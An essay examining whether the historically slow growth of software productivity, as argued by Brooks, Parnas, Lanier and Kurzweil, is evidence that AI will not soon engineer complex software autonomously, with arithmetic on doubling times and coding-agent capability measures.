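# Software progress rates as evidence about autonomous software engineering by AI

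## The argument from slow software progress, and what it would have to show

The argument from slow software progress holds that artificial intelligence (AI) will not soon produce complex software reliably by itself. Its proponents point out that computers have become faster and cheaper at a rate no other technology has matched, while the writing of programs has improved slowly, and many finished programs still crash or let intruders in. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier reasoned this way in *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay published online by Edge in 2000, in which he complained that "software breaks before it bends". Opponents reply that the record of human programmers is weak evidence about learned systems, which are programs whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data or feedback rather than from rules a person wrote.

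The dispute is about autonomous software engineering, in which AI turns a stated need into working software and keeps it working as needs change, with no person writing or correcting the code. That is a demanding standard, and it helps to know what the work involves before asking whether AI can do it.

### What software work consists of

Programmers write a program as text in an artificial language with a strict grammar, and the computer carries out the instructions literally, including any mistakes. Writing the code is only one stage of the work. If a clinic wants patients to book appointments online, somebody first has to settle the requirements, such as whether a patient may cancel an hour beforehand, who may read the reason for the visit, and what happens to the day's bookings when a doctor falls ill. Design comes next, which means deciding how the program stores bookings and how its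 parts exchange information. Then programmers write the code, test it and release it. Maintenance begins at release and lasts as long as the clinic uses the program, because privacy laws and phones change, and the clinic may merge with another that keeps its records differently.

Outsiders tend to think of software engineering as just coding. In MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025), the computer scientist Armando Solar-Lezama calls this "the undergrad programming part", where someone hands over a description of a small function and the programmer implements it. The IEEE Computer Society's *SWEBOK Guide V4.0 Topics* (Software Engineering Body of Knowledge) lists 18 areas, starting with requirements. In *No Silver Bullet* (1987), the computer scientist Fred Brooks thought that deciding precisely what to build was the hardest single part, because clients cannot specify a modern program completely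 until they have tried some version of it. SWEBOK's *Chapter 5* attributes a major share of a program's lifetime cost to maintenance, and more than 80 percent of maintenance goes to something other than correcting faults.

Some of this work adds no new function. Gu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering*, describe a year-long move from one version of the programming language Scala to the next. They grade tasks by scope (one function, one file or a whole project) and separately by logical complexity. A competition puzzle may be logically complex but fit within twenty lines, while a simple change of format may touch every file a company owns, so skill at such puzzles is weak evidence of skill at making simple changes across a large codebase.

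Programmers usually find out whether a program works by testing it. A test is a small program that runs the main one on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. For the clinic, one test might send two requests for the last free slot at the same moment and check that only one succeeds. SWEBOK's *Chapter 4* defines testing as a check on a finite set of cases drawn from a range that is usually infinite. Even a finite range quickly becomes too large to test completely. A program that adds two 32-bit whole numbers accepts about 18 billion billion pairs of inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need nearly 600 years to try them all.

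How strongly a passing test supports a program therefore depends on how well the test cases were chosen. The support is weaker if the programmer, human or AI, could see the cases and write code to fit them, so careful studies use held-out tests, which the programmer cannot see while writing. Formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, covers every input. But it does not show that the specification was what anybody wanted, an objection Brooks raised in 1987.

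### Coding agents

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program by itself. A coding agent is a language model connected to ordinary software that carries out actions for it, so it can read files, run commands, and test and revise its code over many steps.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the loop in Codex, OpenAI's agent. The surrounding software sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs the command, adds the output to the text so far, and sends it all back to the model. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model replies without requesting a tool. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives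 an example for a rival agent. Asked to fix failing tests, Claude Code might run the tests, read the error messages, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

In this loop, the agent gets much of its information about whether its code works from test output, so an error that no test exposes can survive every round. The accumulated text must also fit within a limit, called the context window. When the text nears that limit, the software replaces it with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may be lost. Losing them can cause mistakes on a long project.

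Using a coding agent is not yet autonomous software engineering, because a person who reads the result and asks for a correction is still doing part of the engineering, even if the agent wrote all the code. Even the highest level of autonomy that Gu and colleagues define lets the AI consult a human when needed or for a final check.

### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

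1. Software productivity, the amount of working software produced per unit of human labour, has grown slowly.
2. Existing software is insecure and brittle, brittleness being the tendency to fail outright after a small error or change where other things would degrade gradually.
3. These facts reflect limits that bind any builder, human or machine.
4. Therefore machines will not soon build complex software reliably on their own.

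Records of past projects can confirm or refute the statements about productivity and brittleness, but not the claim that the limits apply to any builder, and the argument depends mostly on that claim. Writers have defended the conclusion in two ways that are easy to confuse.

One is extrapolation, which assumes that whatever produced the past rate of improvement will go on producing it. Suppose a program takes 10,000 hours of human work, ten of which are spent stating the need. Autonomous engineering would cut the labour to those ten hours, a thousandfold rise in productivity, or about ten doublings. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil, replying to Lanier in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, estimated that software productivity doubled roughly every six years. At that pace, ten doublings take sixty years. The hours are invented, but the calculation shows how a slow rate can support the conclusion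 that autonomous engineering will not arrive soon, though not that it will never arrive.

Better measurements could undermine the extrapolation by showing that past progress was faster than people believed, and so could a lasting break in the trend. A more basic objection is that the extrapolation may use the wrong data. If machines' ability to build software depends on computing power and training data, even an accurate curve fitted to human teams does not describe it.

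The other defence is that the way software has failed is evidence of an intrinsic limit. It uses Brooks's distinction between essential complexity, which lies in the problem itself, and accidental complexity, which comes from the tools used to express a solution. The clinic's rules about cancellations are essential complexity, because they stay just as intricate whoever writes them down and in whatever language. In his essay for Edge, Lanier asks whether software is unwieldy because people make mistakes or because of what software is.

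On this version the speed of past progress hardly matters, but the reasoning has a gap. People face the same essential complexity and still build operating systems and banking networks. A limit that applies equally to people and machines implies that programs written by machines will have flaws too, but not that machines will fail at tasks people manage. To reach the conclusion, a defender has to add either that machines lack something people use to cope with complexity, or that "reliably" means better than people have done so far. The second addition would make the conclusion true but much less interesting.

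A complex program would count against an intrinsic limit if an AI built it from a stated need, it passed held-out tests, and the AI then kept it working through a series of changes without anyone correcting the code. One clear case would show that this is possible, but showing that AI can do it reliably would require a success rate over many cases, including the failures that developers have no reason to publicise. Evidence about the causes of flaws and delays would also matter. Brooks traced some of them to poor communication within teams and to the loss of understanding when staff leave, and it is an open question how much these problems would affect AI.

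Failures by coding agents at any one time are only weak evidence for the limit, because an immature technology would fail in the same way. The evidence would be stronger if agents stopped improving on large programs while they kept improving on small ones.

### Four quantities called software progress

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the phrase "software progress", which may refer to the productivity of human programmers. Kurzweil used it in this sense when he gave his personal estimate that productivity doubles every six years. In Edge, he said that teams of three or four people were finishing in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people a year or more 25 years earlier. If "a few months" means three, labour fell from about 144 person-months to about ten, so productivity doubled every six to seven years. This fits his estimate, but it is based on one man's recollection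 of his own projects.

The phrase may also refer to the reliability of finished software, meaning how often it fails, how many defects remain in it, and how easily an attacker can get in. Reliability and productivity can move in opposite directions. For example, a team that stops testing will deliver more code per hour for a while, but more defects will remain in that code.

AI researchers mostly use "software progress" in a different sense, to mean gains in the efficiency of the methods that train AI models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) defines it as a reduction in the training compute (the amount of calculation) needed to reach a given level of capability. Its best guess is a reduction of about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that the compute requirement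 halved about every eight months.

These figures are less certain than they look. According to Epoch AI, much of the gain may come from better data, and some of it from a few innovations that help more as models grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate of 22,000-fold algorithmic progress over ten years, against 32-fold for Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. But it finds that the algorithmic gain for small training runs could be only about 20-fold, less than the gain from hardware. None of these figures measures how quickly anyone writes ordinary software, such as a booking system.

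Finally, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, measure the difficulty of the software tasks that AI completes by a time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which they estimate that a model succeeds at a given rate, usually 50 percent. They found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

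A model can have a long time horizon and still be unreliable, because a horizon measured at 50 percent success is the task length at which the model fails half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimates that it takes two doublings of the time horizon, or about 14 months, for models to go from completing a task half the time to completing it 80 percent of the time, which still leaves one failure in every five attempts.

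### Doubling times over ten years

If a quantity grows at a steady percentage rate, its doubling time is the time in which it becomes twice as large. Over a period t, a quantity with doubling time d grows by the factor

growth = 2^(t/d)

with t and d in the same unit. For a doubling every six years, ten years contain 10/6, or 1.67, doublings, and 2^1.67 is about 3.2. The formula also runs backwards. Growth by a factor F in time t requires a doubling time of t divided by log₂ F. Since log₂ 10 is 3.32, a tenfold gain in ten years needs a doubling about every three years. Seven months goes into 120 months 17.1 times, and 2^17.1 is about 145,000.

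| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in ten years | An estimate at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 12% | 3.2 times | Programmers' productivity (Kurzweil, 2001) |
| 3 years | 26% | 10 times | None: the pace a tenfold decade requires |
| 2 years | 41% | 32 times | Moore's law |
| 1 year | 100% | 1,024 times | Processor price-performance (Kurzweil, 2001) |
| 8 months | 183% | 33,000 times | Efficiency of language-model training |
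| 7 months | 228% | 145,000 times | Time horizon of AI models |

Compounding magnifies small errors in the doubling time, which Kwa and colleagues estimate at 207 days, with a 95 percent interval from 166 to 240. Over ten years, a doubling time of 240 days gives growth of about 38,000 times, and one of 166 days gives about 4.2 million times. The 145,000 figure is therefore best read as an illustration of the formula rather than a forecast.

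Comparing 145,000 with 3.2 does not settle the question, because the numbers have different units. Productivity is software per hour of labour, while a time horizon is the number of hours a person would need for a task, which depends on the person. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to their own organisation's code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

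The starting points differ too. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and several doublings from there saved employers no money. If the horizon instead grew 145,000 times from the 110 minutes that Kwa and colleagues measured for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, it would reach about 130 years of full-time work for one person. Large organisations do projects of that size, but it is doubtful that a single number still describes their difficulty.

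Converting one quantity into the other requires knowing how much of the work the machine takes over. If AI removes a share s of the human labour and leaves the rest unchanged, productivity rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). Automating half the work therefore doubles productivity, no matter how well the machine does its half. Brooks applied the same reasoning to object-oriented programming, a way of organising code, and argued that it could bring a tenfold gain only if the labour it removed had been nine-tenths of the total.

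Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds a less rigid model, which covers AI research rather than software work in general. It separates capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the output per unit of compute on those tasks. Plentiful output on automated tasks can partly make up for scarce output on the rest, so the ceiling on total output is higher. With half the tasks automated and unlimited compute, Tadepalli's formula and chosen parameter give about six times the output that the researchers would produce alone. Only automating more tasks raises this ceiling, however efficient AI becomes at the tasks it can already do.

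The simple formula also makes it risky to extrapolate from slow past progress. Automating half of the work only doubles productivity, but going from 90 to 99 percent automation raises the gain from tenfold to a hundredfold. Productivity could therefore grow slowly for decades and then very fast once machines began to take over the last tasks that still needed people.

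## The software crisis and the case that programming would stay slow, 1968 to 1999

People in computing complained about slow and unreliable programming long before anyone used the complaint to make predictions about AI. In October 1968 the NATO Science Committee brought more than fifty computer users, manufacturers and university teachers from eleven countries to Garmisch, Germany. The organisers called the subject "software engineering" as a provocation, since the phrase implied that software makers lacked the theory and discipline that other engineers had. *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969) reports the discussions, including the disagreements, largely in the participants' own words.

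### The complaints at Garmisch

Some participants spoke of a "software crisis". Two of them, David and Fraser, described a widening gap between what developers promised and what their programs did, and between estimated and actual costs. A frequent example was OS/360, the operating system (the program that runs a computer's other programs) for a new range of IBM machines. Citing IBM's head, T. J. Watson, David said OS/360 cost more than $50 million a year during development and took at least 5,000 person-years of work. Another participant, Kinslow, said he had never seen an engineer build a bridge of unprecedented span, from new materials, for a new kind of traffic, yet IBM had done the equivalent with OS/360.

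The errors were larger for newer tasks. According to David, estimates of effort were likely to be too low by a factor of 2.5 to 4 for software with new concepts, but were often accurate to within 10 to 30 percent for tasks similar to earlier ones. McClure blamed the industry for refusing to re-engineer last year's model and never letting its staff build up relevant experience.

Output also varied with the kind of program. Harr, who worked on a computerised telephone exchange, reported that programmers produced about 515 words of finished program per person-year on the software that operated the exchange, and 2,230 on the compiler, which translates a programming language into machine instructions. A single productivity figure would have hidden this fourfold difference within one project.

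The participants worried more about reliability than cost, because computers were moving into hospitals and air traffic control. When Opler asked how many errors people should accept in a million instructions, Perlis drew laughter by answering "Seven". Harr's exchange could be out of service for no more than two hours in 40 years. His team planned for the program to still contain errors when it went live, which it did.

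Not everyone accepted the word "crisis". Buxton pointed out that 99 percent of computers worked tolerably well. Kolence said that sorting and payroll programs were in no trouble at all, and that the difficulties lay with large systems. Naur and Randell themselves warned that the conference had understated the field's achievements. The historian Hellige (2006) calls the conference's description of the crisis greatly exaggerated and notes that it came with ready-made remedies. The Garmisch conference is good evidence that very large and novel projects went badly in the 1960s, but it did not survey software as a whole.

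Most of the proposed remedies concerned how people should work. McIlroy, of Bell Telephone Laboratories, wanted an industry of standard components that programmers could order from a catalogue, as other engineers order screws. He counted 300 possible versions of the sine function alone, based on ten levels of precision, two ways of representing numbers, five input ranges and three degrees of protection against bad input. He thought suppliers could generate most of them automatically from a few models. Others asked for better training, or for gradual improvement of systems that already worked. Ross said there was no worse word than "breakthrough", and feared that somebody in power would believe a person who claimed to have an easy solution.

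Half a century later, in *Fifty Years of Software Engineering*, Randell judged that the packaged software industry, which did not exist in 1968, had been very successful. He thought some large systems built for a single customer still had the old problems.

### Parnas on missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", and the Pentagon began the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Its software would have to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys and direct weapons at the warheads. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft, joined the programme's advisory panel on computing and resigned in June 1985. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains the eight short essays he submitted with his resignation.

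He began by explaining why software is less reliable than other engineering products. Traditional engineers mostly work with continuous systems, where a small change in the input always causes a correspondingly small change in the output. If a beam bends slightly under 20 tonnes and a little more under 40, an engineer can be confident about 30 tonnes without testing it. A program is a discrete system, which jumps between separate states, and nothing guarantees that similar inputs lead to similar results. A clinic's booking program may handle 28 February and 1 March correctly and still crash on 29 February because the programmer got the leap-year rule wrong.

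Engineers can manage without continuity if a system has few enough states to test them all, or if it consists of many copies of a small part, so that they need to test only the part. Parnas thought this repetition was why computer hardware was fairly reliable despite being discrete. Software has neither property. A program that stores just 300 independent yes-or-no values has 2^300 states, or about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and programmers seldom have a good reason to write the same thing many times. Parnas did not expect better technology to remove this difference.

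He argued that so much software still works well enough to use because programming is a craft of trial and error. Programmers do not expect to be right the first time, they spend at least as long testing and correcting a program as writing it, and managers release it once new errors turn up slowly enough. Corrections continue after release. The military flew programmers to ships by helicopter, and debugging notes covered the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam.

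This way of working was not possible for SDI. Nobody could test the system realistically before a nuclear war, the war would be too short for repairs, and the enemy could change the characteristics of its missiles and decoys on the day of the attack. Parnas therefore concluded that nobody could have good reason to trust the system before its first use. This is narrower than the claim that large software cannot work.

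Parnas did not expect AI to help. In 1985 the term often meant rule-based programming, in which researchers asked human experts for their rules of thumb and encoded the answers. Parnas found such rules inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate. Developers added a rule whenever the program got a case wrong, so no one knew when it would fail. He had seen outstanding AI work that used other methods, but most of it solved one specific problem, and he found no general technique he could apply elsewhere. He also doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight, so some SDI problems had no human experts to copy.

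Parnas was even less impressed by automatic programming, the generation of a program from a statement of what it should do. He wrote that the phrase had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than people had at the time. In the 1940s it referred to software that punched the right holes in paper tape when a programmer typed a short code. He argued that writing a specification that describes the steps of a solution is itself programming. Programs generated from a description of the problem alone, he said, were usually woefully inefficient, and nobody had the information to write a trustworthy specification for SDI.

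John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought that the critics were exaggerating their technical case for political reasons. In a July 1985 letter, McCarthy (1985) pointed to AT&T's telephone-switching program, which had 50 million lines, compared with an estimated 6 to 10 million instructions for SDI. He said the program had worked well from the moment it went into operation. He proposed simulated battles harsher than a real attack and computer-checked proofs for parts of the missile software. A week later, in his *Statement on SDI* (1985), he added that no principle of computer science limits how many correct lines of code people can write.

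McCarthy was right about the principle, and his example of the telephone exchange shows that size alone does not make a program untrustworthy. But the example does not rebut Parnas's argument about testing. Callers are not trying to defeat the exchange, and engineers can repair it the next morning if it fails. A simulated battle includes only the attacks its designers thought of.

### Essence and accident

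Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of OS/360, wrote "No Silver Bullet" for a conference in Dublin in 1986, and a magazine reprint the following year made it famous. He predicted that no single advance in technology or management would bring a tenfold improvement in software productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade, but he thought that many innovations together, with disciplined effort, should bring one.

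He thought people expected too much of software because they compared it with hardware. The price-performance of computers had improved a millionfold in 30 years, doubling every 18 months, and no other technology had ever improved that fast. Software was progressing at a more normal speed.

Brooks argued that the essence of a program is a set of interlocking concepts, such as its data, the relations among the data and the procedures that use them, and that this essence stays the same whatever language the programmer writes in. He called the difficulties that tools add "accidental", meaning incidental. He believed that the hard part was specifying, designing and testing the concepts, and he called syntax errors "fuzz" by comparison.

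He gave four properties of software that no tool could remove:

- **Complexity.** No two parts of a program are alike, because programmers merge similar parts into one. A larger program therefore has more different parts, not just more parts, and the interactions among them grow faster than its size. Brooks traced unreliability to this, because nobody can list all the states, and also security holes, late delivery and misunderstandings within teams.
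- **Conformity.** Physicists can hope for simple laws behind a complicated world, but programmers have to fit rules and formats that different people invented at different times for no common reason. If every insurer that the clinic deals with wants its claims in a different form, no redesign of the clinic's program will simplify that.
- **Changeability.** Users who like a program think of new uses for it, and a successful program outlives the machine it first ran on. Owners also demand changes to software more readily than to buildings, because they can see what it costs to move a wall.
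- **Invisibility.** A floor plan lets an architect and a client notice that a room has no door. Software has no shape in space, so a designer needs several overlapping diagrams, for instance of the order of operations, the movement of data and the dependencies among parts.

### The arithmetic of a tenfold gain

The formula for automation, 1/(1 − s), also applies here, where s is the accidental share of all effort. Even a tool that eliminated all accidental work would therefore bring a tenfold gain only if that work had been nine tenths of the total.

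The formula also explains why earlier progress was hard to repeat. High-level languages let programmers write in something closer to mathematics or English than to machine code, and Brooks wrote that most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. By the formula, these languages removed at least four fifths of the labour of the time, which later tools could not remove again. Time-sharing, which let programmers work with a computer interactively instead of waiting hours for results, also had a limit, because people do not notice further improvement once the machine responds within about a tenth of a second.

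The same arithmetic applies to Brooks's own hope of a tenfold gain from all improvements combined. If 50 of every 100 hours go to accidental work, eliminating it leaves 50 hours. A tenfold gain allows only ten, so the essential work would have to shrink fivefold. Brooks therefore looked for ways to reduce or improve the essential work. He recommended buying finished software, building quick prototypes to help clients find out what they wanted, growing programs step by step from a version that already runs, and training great designers.

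### Expert systems, automatic programming and proofs

Brooks examined the AI of his day as a possible silver bullet. An expert system applies a general reasoning program to a base of rules taken from human specialists. He imagined one that could suggest tests or likely causes of a fault, and thought the greatest benefit would be to give inexperienced programmers the accumulated wisdom of the best. He called this "no small contribution" because the gap between the best programmers and the average was very wide. But somebody had to find experts who knew why they did what they did, and then extract that knowledge. He expected little from speech and image recognition, because he thought the hard part of building software was deciding what to say rather than saying it.

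Brooks largely agreed with Parnas about automatic programming, though he allowed exceptions. Programs that generated sorting routines worked well, and some systems could write programs for solving differential equations. A few parameters described each problem, many solution methods were known, and explicit rules existed for choosing among them. Brooks found it hard even to imagine how the approach could extend to ordinary software.

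He expected formal verification to matter for things like the secure core of an operating system, but he objected that it took so much work that people had verified only a few substantial programs. That objection has weakened now that AI can write machine-checked proofs. He also objected that much of the real work lies in finding the errors in the specification, and that objection has not weakened.

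Charles Rich and Richard Waters knew the difficulties firsthand from their Programmer's Apprentice, an MIT project to build an intelligent assistant that would help a person write, debug and develop software. According to *Towards a Programmer's Apprentice (Again)*, the assistant was not practical when its inventors first proposed it. In *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, Rich and Waters (1992) restated a list of myths they had published in 1988. They criticized what they called the "cocktail party" description, in which a user who knows nothing about programming writes a brief request, and a machine that knows nothing about the user's business returns an efficient program.

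They replied that a request can be brief only if the listener already knows the subject well enough to fill in what the speaker leaves out. An automatic programmer for all purposes would have to be an expert in every field, and they saw no sign that AI was close to that. So researchers had to give up part of the goal. Some built higher-level languages for professional programmers, some built generators for one narrow field, and others, like Rich and Waters, built assistants that left part of the work to a person.

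Rich and Waters also argued that no request for software could ever be complete, and gave a cash machine as an example. A bank can easily say that the user inserts a card, enters a password, and chooses an account and an amount. That leaves open what each screen looks like, how the bank protects its password records from its own staff, how quickly the machine must respond, and what it should do about every possible failure of the card, the telephone line or the central computer. Clients rely on the programmer to make reasonable assumptions about such things in good faith. They also change their minds when they see a first version, so programming is a dialogue. Rich and Waters expected future systems to resemble vacuum cleaners more than self-cleaning ovens, because they would save a lot of labour but still leave a lot to do.

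### Brooks's review in 1995

Nine years into the decade his prediction covered, Brooks (1995) concluded in *"No Silver Bullet" Refired* that it still held. He wanted to hear from any independent customer who had made a tenfold gain from a single product or method, but none had come forward. His forecast of a tenfold gain from all advances combined now looked too optimistic.

The figures his correspondents gave him were impressions from experienced people. Capers Jones, who collected data on software projects, believed that modern methods had brought a threefold gain between two equivalent business programs written ten years apart. That is a doubling about every 6.3 years, close to the six years Kurzweil proposed in 2001. Ed Yourdon saw people getting a fivefold improvement from workstations and tools. Tom DeMarco had seen no organisation achieve a tenfold one.

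Brooks conceded that his argument depended on how much of the work was accidental, a question of fact that measurement could in principle settle. He had no measurements, but he put the share at about half or less and added that this was his opinion "and that is all". He took some comfort in the fact that none of his critics had put it as high as nine tenths.

Brooks considered the computer scientist David Harel the most careful of those critics. Harel imagined the same essay appearing in 1952, when it would have been absurdly wrong, since programming improved enormously over the following decades. Brooks answered that nobody could have written it then, because accidental difficulties plainly dominated the programming of the 1950s. This is a fair defence, but it means that the essay's conclusion depends on how programming work was divided between accidental and essential difficulties at the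 time. Harel also objected to the ten-year limit. Brooks replied that people had never predicted computing accurately more than a decade ahead, and that a tenfold gain over 40 years would hardly be magical.

### A machine that does the designing

Brooks's prediction covered the years up to 1996, so only the reasoning behind it can apply to later AI. Most of that reasoning is about tools for human designers. A better language or a faster computer can save only the other labour, because a person still has to work out the design. A system that worked out the design itself would also save essential labour, since essential difficulties must be dealt with, but not necessarily by a human.

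Brooks's advice to buy software already relies on this point. A firm that buys an accounting package avoids both the essential and the accidental work, because the vendor has already done both. He argued that using n copies of a program multiplies its developers' productivity by n. To the customer, an AI that designs software would be much like a vendor that builds every package to order.

Brooks considered AI and rejected it, but his main doubts about expert systems concerned the work of getting rules out of human experts. Those doubts do not apply to learned systems, which can acquire a skill from examples even if no expert has ever explained it. Parnas's distrust of programs whose failures nobody can predict applies to learned systems at least as strongly, and would be a good reason not to let one run a missile defence. It is a weaker objection to letting one write ordinary code, because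 people can read and test that code.

Some of the four properties may hinder AI less than they hinder people. Conformity and changeability come from the world outside the program, so any programmer, human or AI, faces them. Complexity and invisibility cause difficulty partly through human weaknesses, such as poor communication and the need for pictures, which AI may not share. The lack of continuity that Parnas described is a property of the program itself, so it limits what tests can prove no matter who wrote the program.

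A defender of Brooks can still reply that someone must decide what to build. This is a good reply, but it applies to only some of the gaps in a request, because knowledge can fill the others. For example, a system that understands banking can work out a sensible response when the line fails halfway through a withdrawal. Even a more intelligent system couldn't work out whether the bank will accept slower withdrawals in exchange for better protection against fraud, because there is no answer until the bank decides. An AI can ask, suggest a default, or build both versions for the bank to try.

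The need for such choices limits the savings but does not make autonomous software engineering impossible. The size of that limit depends on what share of the original labour goes into making decisions, which neither Brooks nor Rich and Waters measured. Rich and Waters predicted that people would use most of any gain to attempt even larger systems, which would require more decisions.

In practice it can be hard to tell a decision from a correction. When a customer tries a first version and says it is not what they meant, they may have changed their mind about what they need, or they may have found a mistake the builder should have avoided.

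## The dispute between Lanier and Kurzweil, 2000 to 2013

Brooks had used the gap between hardware and software progress to dampen hopes for new programming tools. In 2000 Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer, used the same gap to dispute the forecast by Ray Kurzweil and other writers that computers would overtake human intelligence within a few decades. They based this forecast largely on the exponential growth of computing power. Lanier replied that somebody would first have to write the software, and that people had given no evidence that they could.

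### Why faster computers had not produced better software

In his essay for Edge, Lanier attacked the belief that Moore's law improves the quality of information systems as well as the quantity of computation. He reckoned that the same money bought about twice as much computing every 18 months. He thought software showed a "reverse Moore's Law", in which programs grew slower and more bloated as processors got faster, until they used up all the added capacity.

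Lanier's example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them by content. Around 1990 the indexing took an hour. By 2000 his laptop was faster and had more capacity, but he had to leave the program running overnight.

One of Lanier's explanations was that doubling the size of a problem usually more than doubles the time it takes to solve. For example, a program that finds duplicate files by comparing every pair makes about 500,000 comparisons for a thousand files and about two million for two thousand. A computer that is twice as fast would therefore take twice as long to check twice as many files. Another explanation was that the parts of a computer improve at different rates. The capacity of hard disks had grown faster than the speed of the connections that carry data off them, which created a bottleneck. Lanier also blamed legacy code, the old code that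 newer programs still depend on. He argued that legacy code comes to dominate a program as it grows, and that programmers spend more and more effort on small incompatibilities between pieces that other people wrote for other purposes.

The indexing story is weak evidence about whether programmers had become better at writing software, because the newer laptop had room for far more files and Lanier attributed part of the delay to the disk's connection. His point about legacy code is more relevant because it implies that a program becomes harder to change as it grows, even if hardware gets faster.

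Lanier also blamed the pressures on programmers. Making the next programmer's job easier takes time and money, so each one takes shortcuts that leave the program more brittle, and frequent new releases leave even less time for planning. He thought this might happen "even if non-human agents were writing the code". This is one of the few places where he argued for a limit that applies to any builder, but the limit is economic. An AI would have less reason to take shortcuts if it could tidy up code with little time or money, but it would have the same reason as a hurried employee if its developers judged it only on whether the code works today.

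### Layers, germs and helpdesks

Lanier wrote that if the forecasts of superintelligent machines were at all credible, no question mattered more to the future of mankind than whether software is unwieldy by nature or only because of human error. He did not claim to have answered it, but he offered what he called metaphorical support from biology for the view that software is unwieldy by nature.

Lanier suggested that if species are like programs, then nature has a software crisis too. Evolution has produced better ways of evolving, such as sex, but it has always been slow. He thought this might be because searching the possible variations of any very complex system takes a long time. Living things and computers both build up layers that change at different speeds. An operating system changes slowly and supports applications that change faster, and a browser does the same for web pages.

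Lanier then proposed that "a layer that can change fast also can't change very much". For example, germs quickly become resistant to a drug, but they would need a long time to evolve into owls. Similarly, a programmer could write a Java applet, a small program that ran inside a web page, in an afternoon, but it would look much like other applets. Lanier therefore rejected a scenario he attributed to some colleagues. In that scenario, a neural network (a program made of many simple connected units that learns from examples) runs on the Linux operating system, grows with Moore's law, and one day has an insight and rewrites Linux.

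Lanier said only that the trade-off might be inherent, and his evidence was a handful of examples. Neural networks fit the trade-off badly. Training changes the strengths of a network's connections and leaves the operating system underneath the same, yet two networks with nearly identical code can do very different things, such as recognising faces and translating Arabic. A layer that changes quickly can therefore come to behave very differently without any change to the layers below.

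Lanier also described a future in which hardware kept improving for another twenty or thirty years while software stayed mediocre. Maintaining all that computation would occupy almost everyone alive, on what he called "a planet of helpdesks". Most of that time has now passed, and only a small minority of people maintain software for a living. The forecast depended on maintenance work growing with the amount of computation, but a vendor can fix a program once and send the fix to every machine that runs it.

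Lanier wrote that computers would not become superintelligent engineers if software progressed over the next half century as it had over the past one. His conclusion depends on this extrapolation, and he gave no figures for past progress.

### Choosing points to fit a curve

Lanier and Kurzweil spoke one after the other at an event in Atlanta in 2000, where Kurzweil showed many slides of exponential curves. Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fitted the curves he wanted. One slide joined mechanical calculators and silicon chips in a single line, and another ran from the Cambrian explosion to modern technology. Lanier showed that a pessimist could do the same with space exploration, going from Sputnik through Apollo and the space shuttle to the then-recent failures on Mars, though he did not think the resulting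 curve meant anything.

Lanier accepted that exponential growth happens, but thought it was usually local and temporary. Dinosaurs, for example, grew larger in a kind of arms race that eventually stopped. His best example was a 1966 prediction in *Time* magazine that by 2000 automation would leave nobody in America needing to work, and every citizen would receive a comfortable income in the mail. Lanier noted that the prediction failed even though technology and productivity kept growing exponentially, as the magazine had assumed. He suggested possible reasons such as population growth, unequal wealth and the work ethic. A forecaster who is right about a trend can therefore still be wrong about its consequences, whether the forecast is of slow or fast progress.

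Kurzweil replied to the essay and the postscript together in July 2001. He said his curves became clearer as he added more points, and asked whether Lanier really thought that some calculating device from 1901 offered better value than a computer from 2001. He argued that each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then very fast, and then leveling off as it reaches its limits. As those limits approach, researchers are pushed to find a replacement, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and he held that the successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth. He added that cheaper computing is always an advantage, unlike greater size in an animal.

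This is a reasonable defence of Kurzweil's hardware curve, which had many data points. But his only evidence about programmers' productivity was his memory of two kinds of team, 25 years apart, and an exponential curve can be drawn through any two points. The complaint about selection came up again over his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, which contains many more such charts. *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity is Near*, on the forum LessWrong, objects that he does not mention the many technologies that have broken his law.

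### Kurzweil's defence of ordinary software

Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, attributed "engineer's pessimism" to Lanier, meaning the tendency of people immersed in today's difficulties to miss the long-term trend. He recalled biochemists in 1985 who doubted that anyone could transcribe the human genome in 15 years, because they had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of it. At a constant rate the job would have taken 10,000 years, but they would have finished within 14 if the amount transcribed doubled every year.

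Kurzweil also denied that complex software has to be brittle. He wrote that the programs that land aircraft and monitor patients in intensive care very rarely break down, and that he knew of no crash caused by automated landing software. He was answering Lanier's remark that it was "essentially impossible" to make computers do complex tasks in a reliable but modifiable way, without crashes or security breaches. But he left out the next sentence, where Lanier acknowledged that people can approximate this goal at great expense. Landing software fits that description, so the example is consistent with both positions. They disagreed about whether reliability would stay expensive.

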